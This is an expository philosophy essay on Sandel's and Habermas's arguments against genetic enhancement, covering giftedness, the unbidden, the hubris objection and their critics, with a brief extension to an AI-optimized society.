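# Giftedness and the Value of the Unbidden: Arguments Against Perfecting Humanity

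## Where the argument comes from

Some good things in life come without anyone choosing or designing them, such as a musical ear, a daughter's odd sense of humour, or a stranger on a train who becomes a friend. A number of philosophers hold that such things have a value of their own, which people would lose if they planned everything, however well they planned. The two best-known versions of this argument come from bioethics. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that parents who design their children lose the sense that human talents are gifts. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist, argues that a person whom others have designed may be unable to regard her life as her own. Both were writing about genetic intervention in the early 2000s.

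### Enhancement and the tools for it

Enhancement means changing a person's body, mind or genes to improve normal traits, while therapy means treating or preventing disease. Giving growth hormone to a child whose body makes too little of it is therapy, but giving it to a healthy boy because his parents would like him to be taller is enhancement. The line between the two is blurry. A vaccine, for example, improves on normal immunity, yet almost everyone would call it medicine. Habermas (2003) concedes this in *The Future of Human Nature*, where he treats a stronger immune system as both an improvement and a clinical goal. Neither he nor Sandel objects to healing the sick.

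In embryo selection, a couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilization, a clinic reads some of the DNA in cells from each, and the couple chooses which one to implant. When Habermas wrote, doctors recommended the test mainly to parents who risked passing on a hereditary disease, but he saw that its purpose could change. A couple with one embryo can only decide whether to implant it, while a couple with several healthy ones can ask which is best, so screening out a disease can gradually become picking a preferred child. Selection still adds nothing to the genome, and the parents get a child they might have had anyway.

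Gene editing changes DNA. An edit to a patient's body cells stays with that patient, but an edit to an egg, sperm or early embryo (the germ line) can also pass to later generations, who cannot consent to it beforehand.

The traits that ambitious parents would most like to choose, such as height and intelligence, are harder to target because they depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing very large numbers of people. To calculate a person's polygenic score, they multiply the number of copies of each variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) by its estimated effect, then add up the results. The score loosely predicts the trait, and researchers can calculate it without knowing how any of the genes work.

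### A short story, a committee and two books

Sandel's version of the argument began in the President's Council on Bioethics. The Council's executive director recounts in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that President George W. Bush created it in late November 2001 to advise him on questions such as human cloning. One of the eighteen original members writes in The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* that he thinks the Council changed the character of public bioethics, at least for a time. At the first meeting, on 17 January 2002, the chairman, Leon Kass, had the members discuss Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Birth-Mark", in which a scientist cannot bear the small red mark on his wife's cheek and kills her in removing it.

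The theologian William F. May opened that discussion. In the transcript, *Science and the Pursuit of Perfection* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2002), he moves quickly from marriage to parenthood. He says parents owe a child both accepting love, taking him as he is, and transforming love, wanting him to flourish. In his view, ambitious parents overdo the transforming and come to see themselves as flawed manufacturers when they are really "imperfect recipients of a gift."

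Later the same day the members turned to cloning, in the session that became the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning 1* (2002). Before hearing objections, Kass asked what people value in ordinary procreation. The members found this much harder to answer, until May suggested the element of the strange. Parents, he said, expect the baby on the Gerber label and get a prune. He compared a child to an immigrant from the future who was not on the ship when the others made their covenant, and said that families and societies have to learn to be open to such strangers. Sandel had been considering two possible objections to cloning, that it is asexual and that it makes a child's genetic traits a matter of choice. He thought May's remark explained what was wrong with choosing traits, which was that it asserts mastery, and that the objection to asexual reproduction was therefore unnecessary.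 Gilbert Meilaender, another theologian, was not so sure that the two objections could be separated.

In February 2002, Sandel used a thought experiment to try to separate the objection to copying a child from the objection to designing one (President's Council on Bioethics, *Human Cloning 7*, 2002). In the first case, a fertility clinic clones babies but sends each couple home with one at random, so that no parents get the child they copied. In the second, a woman has an ordinary pregnancy but takes a pill that selects her child's sex, height, strength and intelligence. Sandel expected people to object more to the pill. If they do, the trouble with cloning is the deliberate design, and the copying is incidental.

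Scientists on the Council thought this sort of discussion premature. Janet Rowley thought anyone was so unlikely to assemble the right combination of genes that she feared the subject would discredit the Council's report. William Hurlbut guessed that traits involving many genes would exceed the available computing power for decades, maybe forever. Both were thinking of building a genome to order. Selecting embryos by polygenic score requires much less, since a clinic ranking five existing embryos needs only scores that predict a trait somewhat better than chance. So the reply that design is too remote to worry about is weaker for selection than for editing.

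At the January session of the President's Council on Bioethics, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga complained that his colleagues felt revulsion at cloning and were now looking for reasons to justify it. Kass partly agreed. He pointed out that people have felt the same disgust at things they later came to accept, so anyone who feels it owes others an argument. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Gazzaniga's complaint. Someone who starts from unease and looks for a principle to fit it will probably find one, so the principle needs independent support. By July, when the council issued *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), its members had split over cloning embryos for research. Both of the policies they proposed would have banned cloning to produce children, though the members agreed on that ban more readily than on the reasons for it.

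Sandel offered his grounds in December 2002 in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a discussion paper for the Council. He credits May with the phrase that has since been associated with the argument, "the openness to the unbidden", where the unbidden is what comes to us without our having chosen or controlled it. May's own words in the January cloning session were "the strange" and "the unelected". The Council published its report on enhancement, *Beyond Therapy*, in 2003. Sandel turned his paper into an essay for the *Atlantic*, *The Case against Perfection*, in April 2004, and expanded the essay slightly into a book of the same title in 2007. A colleague from the Council, writing in *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption* in *The New Atlantis*, remarks that Sandel took nearly all his examples from the Council's meetings and that the *Atlantic* article never mentions it.

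Habermas had reached a similar position before Sandel, by different reasoning. His book grew out of lectures he gave in Zurich in September 2000 and Marburg in June 2001. It appeared in German in 2001 and in English in 2003, and he signed its foreword on 31 December 2001, two and a half weeks before Kass's committee met to discuss Hawthorne. German law at the time banned both the genetic testing of embryos and research that destroys them, and the German Science Foundation was pressing for looser restrictions. Habermas wanted reasons for caution that citizens of any faith or none could accept. Sandel was less concerned about avoiding religious ideas, and called the appreciation of giftedness partly a religious sensibility, though one whose appeal reaches beyond religion.

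Habermas died in March 2026 at 96, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Juergen Habermas, influential German philosopher, dies at 96*. Sandel still writes about merit and luck, most recently in *The Tyranny of Merit*, his book on how successful people explain their success. When he accepted the Berggruen Prize for philosophy in April 2026, he told his audience that people at the top wrongly believe their success is their own doing, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Michael Sandel saw it coming*.

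### A steroid that harms nobody

Sandel sets aside the usual objections to enhancement, such as that it is dangerous or that the rich will get it first, to see whether anything would still be wrong with it. He imagines a steroid that is safe and available to every baseball player. He then imagines a cheap and harmless Prozac for people who are not ill, and a way of choosing a baby's sex that kills no embryos, in a society that wants girls as much as boys. In all three cases, he finds that something still troubles him.

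The case shows the limits of the usual objections. Someone who objects only to the drug's side effects has no objection once they are gone, and someone who objects only to unequal access should want the drug subsidized. The essay in The New Atlantis describes a similar argument in *Beyond Therapy*. If only a few people can get an enhancement, inequality may grow; if everyone can, differences in natural talent remain, so universal access need not bring equality either. We also already let people take dangerous risks to excel. Chris Conte, a Chicago Bears football player, said he would rather play in the NFL and die ten or fifteen years early than live long without having played.

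The same essay considers a third worry, that enhancement would put pressure on people who would rather abstain. The author thinks we would hardly mind this pressure if there were nothing wrong with the techniques themselves. That seems too quick, because people reasonably object to an office where nobody dares go home at six, even though there is nothing wrong with working late.

The same is true of the steroid. If a feeling survives the removal of two explanations, we still don't know which of the remaining ones is correct. Some readers may never quite believe that the drug is safe, even when told to assume it. Others may object to the waste, since if every player takes the steroid, the rankings may stay roughly where they were and the whole league is on drugs for nothing. Sandel considers another explanation, the loss of human agency. As the drug contributes more to the performance, our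 admiration moves from the player to his pharmacist. In the extreme case, Sandel imagines a bionic batter whose implanted computer chips perfect his swing, so that he hits every strike for a home run. Those home runs would be the inventor's achievement. Sandel sees a good deal in this account but thinks the deeper fault is the drive to mastery. He needs a separate argument for that, because the steroid case removes two other explanations without showing that his is correct.

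Habermas observes that when he wrote, nearly everyone rejected human cloning and germ-line intervention, and "obviously not only because of the risks they involve." The inequality that worries him is between the person who decides on the genes and the person who has to live with them, so a state that offered the treatment free to every couple would only create more of it. He also does not base his argument on the embryo's right to life, because he thinks both sides of the abortion dispute rely on worldviews that a pluralistic society should leave open.

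Sandel and Habermas disagree about whom genetic design harms. Sandel objects to its effect on the parents, who trade humility for control. He denies that it robs the child of a choice, since no child picks her own height or eye colour anyway. Habermas is concerned with the child. His central example is an adolescent who learns that someone else's intentions shaped her body before she was born, and who cannot challenge them as she could a strict upbringing. Habermas's objection would be weaker if she didn't mind what she learned, and Sandel's would be weaker if her parents had designed her reluctantly, with no desire for mastery. Neither change would affect the other objection.

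### From genes to an optimized future

Sandel and Habermas were writing about genetic intervention, not artificial intelligence. The chips in Sandel's paper belong to an imaginary baseball player, and Habermas dismisses talk of superior robots as adolescent speculation. But their objections are not specific to genes. Sandel recommends openness to the unbidden, in families and in the wider world, as a way to learn to live with the unexpected and restrain the impulse to control. Habermas objects to one person irreversibly setting the terms on which another lives. Either concern could arise wherever somebody learns to predict and steer what used to happen by luck, such as which lessons a child gets, whom she meets and what she comes to want. Taken far enough, this steering leads to an optimized future, a society in which AI systems choose most outcomes so as to score highly on some measure of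 the good.

Such a society would be like the safe steroid, but on a very large scale. Suppose that the AI systems make no dangerous mistakes and that everybody shares in the benefits. These assumptions set aside two familiar complaints about AI, that it will do harm and that a few people will own it, just as the steroid example set aside liver damage and cheating. We can then ask again whether anything is missing. If Sandel and Habermas are right about children, there is some reason to expect that something would be missing here too.

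One reason for doubt is that parents who pick an embryo have motives, whereas it is not obvious whose hubris is at issue when the choice comes from a system that nobody in particular directs. Another is that Habermas believes a grown child can come to terms with her upbringing in a way that she cannot with a designed genome, and most of what an AI system might arrange for her looks closer to upbringing. On the other hand, the parents in the original debate would have removed very little chance from their child's life. A couple who had chosen their son's height in 2002 would still have raised him among neighbours, teachers and accidents that nobody had picked. In an optimized future, the choosing would extend to the neighbours, the teachers and as many of the accidents as the systems could predict.

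## What "gift" and "unbidden" mean

In his paper for the President's Council, Sandel gives two descriptions of what ambitious parents lose. They stop seeing life as a gift, and they are no longer open to the unbidden. He calls the two ideas "closely akin". They do overlap a good deal, but a gift can be asked for, like a present from a couple's wedding list, and something unbidden, like a burst pipe, need not be a gift. Some objections to Sandel work against only one of the ideas, so it helps to consider them separately.

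On Sandel's definition, people acknowledge giftedness when they accept that their talents and powers are not entirely of their own making, however hard they practise, and that some things in the world are not theirs to use however they like. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2011) sets out to defend Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, but begins by admitting that this passage doesn't sound like a conclusive argument. Our talents are certainly not all our own work, and that would stay true even if genetic engineering let us pick them, because picking a talent well takes judgement, and nobody can have chosen all of her own judgement. But nothing follows from this about what we should do, since we also dam rivers that we didn't make. The claim that some things are not ours to use however we like may mean only that some things will always be beyond our power, in which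 case there is nothing to decide. If it means that we ought to leave some things alone, Sandel needs to give a reason beyond the fact that we didn't make them.

### What makes something a gift

Hauskeller looks for the reason in what a gift is. First, a gift is good for the person who receives it. A human giver must at least intend a benefit, and something that comes from nobody in particular is a gift only if it is good, or seems good to the person who has it. Rubbish is not a gift, even on a birthday, unless the recipient likes it.

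A gift is also something the receiver could not have demanded or earned, and it might just as well not have come. Hauskeller uses this idea against Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favours enhancement and who once looked forward to our experiencing life "as it should have been all along". The phrase makes sense only if people have some natural right to happiness, and Hauskeller can't see where such a right would come from. He thinks every good thing that happens to us is more than we were due.

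Finally, the receiver ought to keep the gift and cherish it. Someone who throws a present away on the grounds that she owns it has misunderstood what a present is. This obligation is peculiar because the giver has no right to anything in return, not even thanks, and demanding a return would turn the gift into a sale. The receiver can also meet this obligation by giving to somebody else. Children rarely repay their parents in full, but they may do as much for their own children. Blood donors often give to strangers because they feel they have received plenty of good they did nothing to deserve.

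If something comes to us without meeting these conditions, Hauskeller calls it merely given. A tendency to migraines is merely given, while a healthy body is both given and a gift.

### The smallpox objection

Sandel needs this distinction because of an objection from Leon Kass, who was mostly his ally. Kass (2003) agreed with Sandel about the enhancers' attitude but pointed out that nature's gifts also include smallpox, malaria, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. If all we know about a condition is that it came from nature, we don't know whether to accept it, train it, medicate it or fight it. Hauskeller reports that John Harris, a philosopher who supports enhancement and seldom agrees with Kass, makes the same point.

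Hauskeller replies that both men confuse the gifted with the given. Smallpox does its victims no good, so it isn't a gift, and a person who appreciates gifts has no reason to welcome it. William May made the point more simply at a public discussion in Washington of Sandel's *Atlantic* essay, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*. He said that Sandel obviously isn't telling anyone to be open to cancer and do nothing about it. May also quoted E. B. White, who said he woke each morning torn between wanting to reform the world and wanting to enjoy it.

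That answers the version of the objection in which Sandel has to be grateful for malaria, but not Kass's question about which parts of our natural endowment to leave alone. On Hauskeller's account, we have to know which parts are good before we can call them gifts. Kass had said much the same. He thought the given could restrain us only where it contained something precious, and he wanted an account of human nature to identify it. He noted that "given" can also mean fixed and specified, as in a mathematical proof. Nature bestows cockroaches as well as humans, but each has its own given nature, and turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing even if he had never thought of his humanity as a gift.

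Sandel ended up close to Kass. When the journalist E. J. Dionne pressed him at the Washington event, he said he did not want to treat nature as inviolable, and he allowed vaccination and surgery. He agreed that anyone defending the ethic of giftedness has to argue for it practice by practice, with some account of the human goods at stake. This is a large concession, because it means that we apply the label "gift" after making most of our moral distinctions on other grounds.

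Smallpox is also the easy case. People mostly want to enhance traits that are already adequate, such as an ordinary memory or ear for music. Hauskeller would count these as gifts, because he thinks a thing can be good in itself and not just better than something worse. Bostrom imagines future music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above muzak. Hauskeller answers that Mozart's greatness doesn't depend on comparison. He seems right about Mozart, but the implication for memory is less clear, since people can cherish a thing and still improve it. A girl who fits better brakes to the bicycle her uncle gave her hasn't insulted him. Hauskeller rightly distinguishes cultivating something from leaving it behind, but this doesn't settle which of the two a memory drug would be.

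Letting a thing count as a gift because it seems good to the person who has it creates a further complication. The actor Michael J. Fox has called his Parkinson's disease a gift because it directed him toward what is right and good, and Hauskeller accepts that a disease can occasionally be one. Even so, few people who believe Fox would choose Parkinson's for a child. Conversely, Commonweal's *Public Philosophy*, a review of Sandel's book of that name, objects that someone with agonizing terminal cancer can reasonably conclude that the gift of life has become a curse. If the person living with a condition decides whether it is a gift, and can change her mind, then her parents can't settle the matter while she is an embryo.

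Hauskeller's reply also fits talents better than it fits children. The accepting love that May asked of parents extends to a child's stammer and bad temper, because parents who accepted only the good parts would not be accepting the child. "Unbidden" is a better word than "gift" for what parents accept, since it includes traits nobody would have wanted.

### A gift from nobody

The philosopher Bill Galston asked Sandel in Washington whether something can be a gift if there is no giver. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist who had come to argue against Sandel, said he had the same question and asked to whom we are supposed to feel indebted. Sandel said he wasn't sure. He named God, nature and chance as possible sources of restraint, thought each might lead to a different ethic, and preferred to leave the question open.

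He was more definite by the time he wrote *The Case against Perfection*. Another Commonweal review, this one of the book, reports his view that people can see life as a gift without believing in a giver. Even firm secularists call a musician or an athlete like Joe DiMaggio gifted, and they may mean only that the ability exceeds our control.

This shows only that the usage is common. But if "gift" means only "beyond our control", smallpox counts as a gift, which is the result Hauskeller tried to avoid. The reviewer of *Public Philosophy* suspects that a gift without a giver makes no more sense than design without a designer. Biologists do discuss the design of the eye without assuming a designer, but this is harmless because they don't go on to ask what the designer would want them to do with their eyes. Sandel, however, draws humility and restraint from the idea of a gift, and these may depend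 on there being a giver, which he has dropped from the meaning.

Hauskeller tries to use gratitude to supply the missing part. People are grateful for their health, for their children, or for being able to see, without being grateful to anyone. He takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Solomon, who saw it as an extension of the gratitude we feel toward other people. Hauskeller thinks Solomon had the order backwards. A child can learn to say "thank you" as a ritual, but to mean it she must already be able to see something as a good she had no right to. He suspects that people either have this capacity or don't. He says that to prove him wrong, someone would have to show that a community could exist whose members were truly grateful to one another but never grateful for being alive. He doubts that such a community could exist.

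The test is strange because whether two feelings always occur together doesn't settle which is more basic. Such people may not be hard to find either, since plenty of us thank the neighbour who jump-starts the car but seldom think about being alive. Hauskeller may also be describing a different feeling. Gratitude is normally directed at a person, unlike gladness at one's luck, and Hauskeller himself writes that we know we have simply been lucky. Still, he has persuaded at least one reader who leans toward enhancement. In the second part of its series on Hauskeller, which appeared at IEET, the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) accepts that parts of our lives can be gifts even if nobody gave them.

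The argument is weakest where it moves from "undeserved" to "gift". Nobody deserves her genes, but plenty of good things are undeserved without being gifts. A man who finds a banknote in the street did not earn it and could not have demanded it, but nobody gave it to him, and it would be odd to tell him to cherish it. We should cherish ordinary presents largely because throwing them away would hurt the giver's feelings. Where there is no giver to hurt, the duty must have another source, most likely the worth of the thing itself. A fine voice, for example, would be just as worth looking after if its owner had bought it.

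Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011) that treating what merely happened as literally a gift, and feeling that one owes thanks for it, is worse than confused. He considers it close to idolatry because it imagines a person where there is none. He thinks atheists are prone to this as well. Richard Dawkins, for example, describes the universe as pitiless and indifferent, which is still a metaphor because only something capable of pity can withhold it.

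This criticism is fair to Solomon, who suggests that we can be grateful to life itself. It is less clearly fair to Hauskeller, who describes a gratitude that isn't directed at anyone. Hauskeller insists that this gratitude is real and that it moves people to give something back. But they can give it to other people, as the blood donors do, and for that they need only think that they have had more luck than they deserved. Kahane has no reason to object to that thought.

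### Unbidden for whom?

Kahane is more interested in the unbidden, which he defines as whatever is outside our control. It needn't be random, or even surprising. We can predict exactly when the sun will rise, for example, but we can't control it.

Sandel tends to treat being unpredictable and being beyond our control as the same thing. In Washington he said that children's qualities are unpredictable, and that this is why parenthood teaches openness to the unbidden. Suppose a clinic could read a fetus's genome and tell the parents their daughter's exact height, her eye colour and whether she would get asthma, but nobody could change any of it. The parents would lose a surprise without gaining any control. A worry about control therefore gives Sandel no reason to object to the clinic. If he objects anyway, he also values surprise, and he needs a separate argument for that.

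Conversely, parents can choose and still not know what they will get. Kahane points out that selecting for complex traits will always be probabilistic, and that an unpredictable environment adds more uncertainty. A couple who picked the embryo with the highest polygenic score for height might well have a short son.

Kahane says the most profound example of the unbidden is the necessary. Not even God can make two plus two equal five, and we can't change what morality requires by wishing. It follows that some things will always be unbidden, whatever clinics learn to do. But this mostly shows that his definition is wider than what Sandel and May had in mind. May compared a child to a stranger, who might have been anybody. Hauskeller's requirement that a gift might just as well not have come is useful because it excludes the truths of arithmetic. Sandel cares about the part of the unbidden that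 could easily have turned out differently.

Kahane's other, more important distinction is between the relatively and the absolutely unbidden. Something is relatively unbidden if it is outside one person's control but somebody else chose it. When a speaker cancels a talk, the cancellation is relatively unbidden for the organizers, because the speaker chose it. If a thunderstorm floods the hall instead, the flood is absolutely unbidden, because nobody chose it. A traffic jam that delays the audience is harder to classify. Kahane describes the absolutely unbidden as what occurs independently of anyone's agency, and a jam results entirely from drivers' decisions. Yet no driver chose the jam or could have prevented it alone. It seems best to count it as absolutely unbidden, because it was outside every agent's control.

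Other people's free actions are always relatively unbidden for us. Kahane thinks we are already open to the unbidden, in a way, when we let others make their own choices. But he adds that we experience the unbidden most acutely when others violently impose their will on us, and he cites Jean Améry, who wrote that nowhere was reality so real as in Auschwitz. So the fact that something came unbidden is no evidence that it is good.

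### Chance without God

Kahane uses the distinction between the relatively and the absolutely unbidden to argue that if God exists and everything that happens has its source in some agent's will, then nothing is absolutely unbidden. Absolutely unbidden things exist only in a universe without God, where nearly everything is absolutely unbidden. Sandel says that the appeal of giftedness reaches beyond religion. Kahane replies that if the unbidden has value, that value can be fully realized only if there is no God.

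His best example is the Moravian Church, an evangelical Protestant movement that at one time settled all important decisions by lot, sometimes including whether a couple should marry. The Moravians believed that God decided how the lots fell, so in their own eyes they were asking him for instructions rather than leaving the decision to chance. A believer who says "Thy will be done" over a misfortune is likewise trusting in a plan.

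Kahane says that if God exists, some agent is ultimately responsible for everything. This argument works if God plans every detail, but it is much weaker if God leaves some things open. A believer may hold that God made a world with real chance in it and does not pick the outcomes. A casino owner is responsible for there being a roulette wheel, but he doesn't choose the winning number. This believer would likewise agree that God is responsible for there being chance in the world, but not for each outcome.

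Sandel may not need the absolutely unbidden. For a couple to feel humble before their daughter, it is enough that they did not design her. If they believe that God chose her, she is only relatively unbidden, but she is a gift in the full sense because she has a giver. An atheist couple's daughter is absolutely unbidden, but she is a gift only in the looser sense that Hauskeller defends. A child cannot be both a gift and unbidden in the strict sense, because a giver is an agent who chose to give. Sandel therefore has to loosen one of these two closely akin ideas.

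### Five cases

A lottery win is good luck, but by Hauskeller's standards it is not a gift, because the winner bought a ticket and the company owes her the prize. Still, if the draw was honest, nobody controlled which number came up, even though people built the machine that drew it.

A surprise chosen by a machine is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose a music service plays a listener a song she has never heard, and she loves it. She didn't choose it, and perhaps no employee did either. The song surprised her, but the program selected it because it predicted that she would almost certainly like it, so the selection wasn't random. Whether anyone chose the song depends on whether we count the program as an agent, or count the company that set its goal as having chosen through it. The song can be a gift only if the program or the company can be a giver.

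| Case | Is it a gift? | Unbidden for the person who gets it? | Absolutely unbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A talent | Yes, if a gift needs no giver | Yes, though the practice is her own | Yes, unless God or a designer chose it |
| A disease | Rarely, since it seldom does her any good | Usually | Usually, but not if someone infected her on purpose |
| A stranger's kindness | Yes, with a giver | Yes | No, the stranger chose it |
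| A lottery win | No, she has a right to the prize | The draw is, but buying the ticket is not | Yes, if the draw is honest |
| A machine-chosen surprise | Only if the program or the company can be a giver | Yes | Not if the program or the company counts as choosing it |

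## Sandel's argument from humility against mastery

Sandel thinks it is wrong for a couple to design their daughter, even if she grows up healthy, happy and free to live as she likes, because doing so damages the parents. He calls this the hubris objection, which can be set out in four premises.

1. Parents who design a child express a drive to mastery, and the practice strengthens that drive.
2. The drive to mastery displaces people's appreciation of what comes to them unchosen.
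3. That appreciation gives parents humility and what Sandel calls "enlarged human sympathies".
4. Humility and these sympathies are worth having.

If all four are true, there is a reason against designing children even when it does the child no harm. Hauskeller thinks critics often miss this and look for damage to the person enhanced, while Sandel is concerned about damage to the enhancer. Hauskeller adds that the reason is only prima facie, since other goods may outweigh humility.

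### Accepting and transforming love

Sandel takes his picture of a good parent from William May, who thinks parents owe a child both accepting and transforming love, and that each corrects the excesses of the other. A father who only accepts his son might let him skip school because that's just how the boy is, and May says such love slides into indulgence and finally neglect. If the father only tries to transform his son, he might rewrite the boy's essays for him, and May says this love "badgers and finally rejects."

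Sandel says in *The Case against Perfection* that parents have a duty to promote their children's excellence, much as athletes have a duty to train. But he objects that ambitious parents have let the impulse to transform their children overwhelm the impulse to accept them. May compared such people to the ancient Gnostics, who despised the given world, and found the same two impulses in science, which both studies the world and remakes it. Sandel calls these impulses beholding and molding, and he sees genetic enhancement as the triumph of molding.

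Parenthood matters so much to Sandel because we don't choose our children, whereas we choose our friends and spouses partly for qualities we find attractive. A parent therefore has to love someone she might never have picked, and he calls this a school for humility.

Sandel exempts healing because, he says, curing a sick child lets her natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them. This fits a broken leg well, but it applies less clearly to a girl born blind, because a surgeon would be giving her sight she never had. Sandel could say that sight is natural to human beings even if it wasn't natural to her, but then he needs to explain why parents should treat the normal human range as a limit. *The Case Against Perfection II*, a review in *America*, concludes that Sandel, like nearly everyone who has tried to separate therapy from enhancement, gave up before he had managed to do so.

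### Two ballplayers and a contented hen

Sandel uses two examples to show that the more familiar objections to enhancement miss something. The first compares two baseball players. Pete Rose had no great natural gifts and excelled through grit, while Joe DiMaggio made the game look effortless. If both turned out to have taken drugs, someone who objects to drugs as a shortcut should think that the drug use offends against the ideal of effort. Sandel disagrees, because he thinks the point of sports is excellence and effort is only a means to it. In his view, drug use offends against the ideal of the gift, because the player carries striving too far by forcing his body to do what it was never able to do.

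This is ingenious, but if excellence is the point, a safe drug that makes everyone play better should be welcome. Sandel must mean excellence that displays a natural gift. That describes DiMaggio, but it makes our admiration for Rose hard to explain, since we admire him for getting so far beyond his gifts. Our ideas about what spoils a sport also change. The critic William Saletan, reviewing the book version of *The Case against Perfection*, pointed out that people once thought it unsporting to have a coach. And even if Sandel is right about baseball, the example only shows what spectators admire. A fan could be disappointed by a home run hit with the help of drugs and still see nothing wrong with parents who want a taller son.

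Hens like to roam, but most laying hens live in small cages. Sandel's second example is a genetic change that would make them content to stay put, so that they suffer less and lay more eggs. He also imagines cows that feel no fear on the way to slaughter, and pigs without hooves, snouts or tails. Many people find these ideas disturbing. Concern for autonomy can't explain why, because a hen has no life plan for the farmer to override. Concern about suffering can't either, because the altered hens would suffer less. Sandel concludes that we are troubled by the unlimited dominion over animals.

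The hen example shows that autonomy doesn't fully explain the unease, but dominion isn't the only other explanation. The farmer altered the bird to suit the cage, and he did it for the eggs, when he could have changed the cage. Suppose he gave his hens stronger bones so that their legs stopped breaking. He would have just as much control over their genes, but few people would be disturbed. The unease seems to depend a good deal on whom the change is for. Parents who choose an embryo for their daughter's sake are more like the farmer who strengthens bones, while parents who want trophies are more like the farmer who alters his hens for the eggs.

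### Do people who enhance want mastery?

Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher at Harvard, challenged the first premise in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), she considered whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and whether such a desire could make enhancement impermissible.

*Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* (Kurtulmuş, 2018) bases its argument on the different ways a person can want mastery. Most obviously, someone can want it as a means. A mother who wants some control over her son's genes so that he will find school easier cares about his schooling, which is outside her own will. Sandel's fear that mastery leaves us "with nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will" therefore doesn't apply to her. A person can also enjoy mastery for its own sake as one thing among many.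 A gardener may love bending nature to her plans and still be delighted by a poppy that seeded itself.

Finally, someone might want only mastery. Kamm imagines a scientist who seeks a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants to conquer nature. He isn't admirable, but his research is clearly permissible, so a bad disposition doesn't by itself make an act wrong. The case also challenges Sandel's exemption for healing. If the drive to mastery is the fault, the scientist has it as much as any parent who designs a child, yet Sandel would welcome the cure.

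Others doubt that the drive is common. Uehiro Centre's *Prometheus and the Drive to Mastery*, a post on Oxford's practical ethics blog, argues that Sandel offers too little evidence that any of his targets has it. People who favour enhancement usually want to change a few particular things and don't think of themselves as seeking total control. The post also points out that Prometheus, whose name Sandel borrows for this drive, was said to have taken away our knowledge of the future, which would be odd if he wanted humans to master nature.

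In *Human Enhancement*, a review of the collection that printed Sandel's essay alongside Kamm's reply, Streiffer (2010) called the reply "absolutely devastating" and thought it left none of Sandel's arguments standing. The reply is very damaging if Sandel is talking about the motives of individual parents, but in his book he says he isn't. Kurtulmuş reports that Sandel denies claiming that people who enhance must be moved by a desire for mastery, or that this motive is a sin no good result could outweigh. He is concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". Someone may have an excellent reason to look at his phone during dinner, but a family in which everybody does it every night has lost something, whatever each person's reasons.

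This reply defends the first premise by changing it. Sandel had said that enhancement both expresses and promotes a bad disposition, and the argument now depends mostly on the claim that it promotes one. Kamm's scientist is no longer a counterexample, because one man's motives are little evidence of how a widespread practice affects people. But the premise is now an empirical claim that parents will grow less humble as choosing traits becomes routine, and Sandel gives no evidence for it. Streiffer makes this complaint about critics of enhancement in general. Researchers could test the claim by following parents who selected embryos for such traits and comparing them with parents who didn't.

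Sandel adds in his restatement that when we change our nature, we change ourselves to fit the world rather than the other way around, which he calls "the deepest form of disempowerment". This explains the contented hen better than hubris did, but it is a different objection, because Sandel had complained that enhancers seek too much power and now says that they give it up. Kurtulmuş finds this idea the more promising of the two and thinks it is really about personhood. He argues that nobody can be open to every possible enhancement and remain a person, and that we resist some enhancements because we would lose our identity. That seems right about someone who would change any of her aims whenever convenient, but it has little bearing on a couple who would like their son to have a better memory.

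### Mastery and wilfulness

Kahane attacks the second premise. He thinks Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept anything outside one's own will. Milton's Satan is wilful, and so is a spoiled child who throws a tantrum when the world doesn't obey him. Pursuing mastery usually teaches people that their will has limits, because nobody masters anything without finding out how much it resists. Parents who use in vitro fertilization to give a child a better start take on an unpleasant process that can easily fail. They are also trying to meet standards they didn't invent, such as what makes a human life go well. Kahane says that if they merely wanted to impose their will, they would presumably pick traits at random, as the natural lottery does.

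Kahane goes further by arguing for a presumption in favour of mastery. People are more likely to get something good by trying than by waiting, so if they value something, they should try to bring it about where this is possible and permissible. Leaving it to chance suggests that they don't much care. A religious believer may trust that God has arranged the outcome, but Kahane thinks everyone else needs a reason to leave things to chance.

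Sometimes there is such a reason, because arranging some goods spoils them. A man who wants his friends to seek out his company can't get this by paying them. Kahane's defence also shows less about humility than it seems to, because well-meant mastery can still involve hubris. Consider a husband who chooses his wife's clothes, her doctor and her friends, all for her own good. Unlike Milton's Satan, he accepts standards outside his own will, but he is still insufferably controlling. Kahane could answer that the husband's fault is overriding his wife's choices, and that an embryo has made none. This is a fair answer, so Sandel can't rely only on our disapproval of the husband. He still has to show that controlling someone who can't yet object also makes people arrogant.

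Hauskeller suggests why the second premise might be true. He quotes Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good, and takes it to mean that a good thing starts to look worse once we compare it with something better. Nick Bostrom begins one of his essays with Bishop Berkeley's thought that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to this world with loathing. Hauskeller says that merely believing there is such a view of the world makes us appreciate our own less, even if we never become angels. He thinks advocates of radical enhancement will always be inclined to say of anything good that we can do better.

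This is the most convincing support for the second premise, and the effect is familiar to anyone who has looked at new kitchens. But it comes from comparing, which parents can do without designing anything. For example, a mother may compare her child with a neighbour's daughter who has just got into medical school.

### Where humility comes from

The fourth premise is also in dispute, but it looks safe. John Harris says he doesn't regard humility as a virtue. Max More, another advocate of enhancement, thinks the Church invented it to keep people on their knees. Hauskeller replies that Sandel wants us to acknowledge that our powers rest on something we didn't make, not to kneel. The philosopher Norvin Richards, whom Hauskeller cites, suggests that humility is the ability to resist the temptation to think too much of oneself. On that account, humility requires neither belief in God nor a low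 opinion of one's abilities. Most of us would want it in a surgeon, who ought to know which operations are beyond her.

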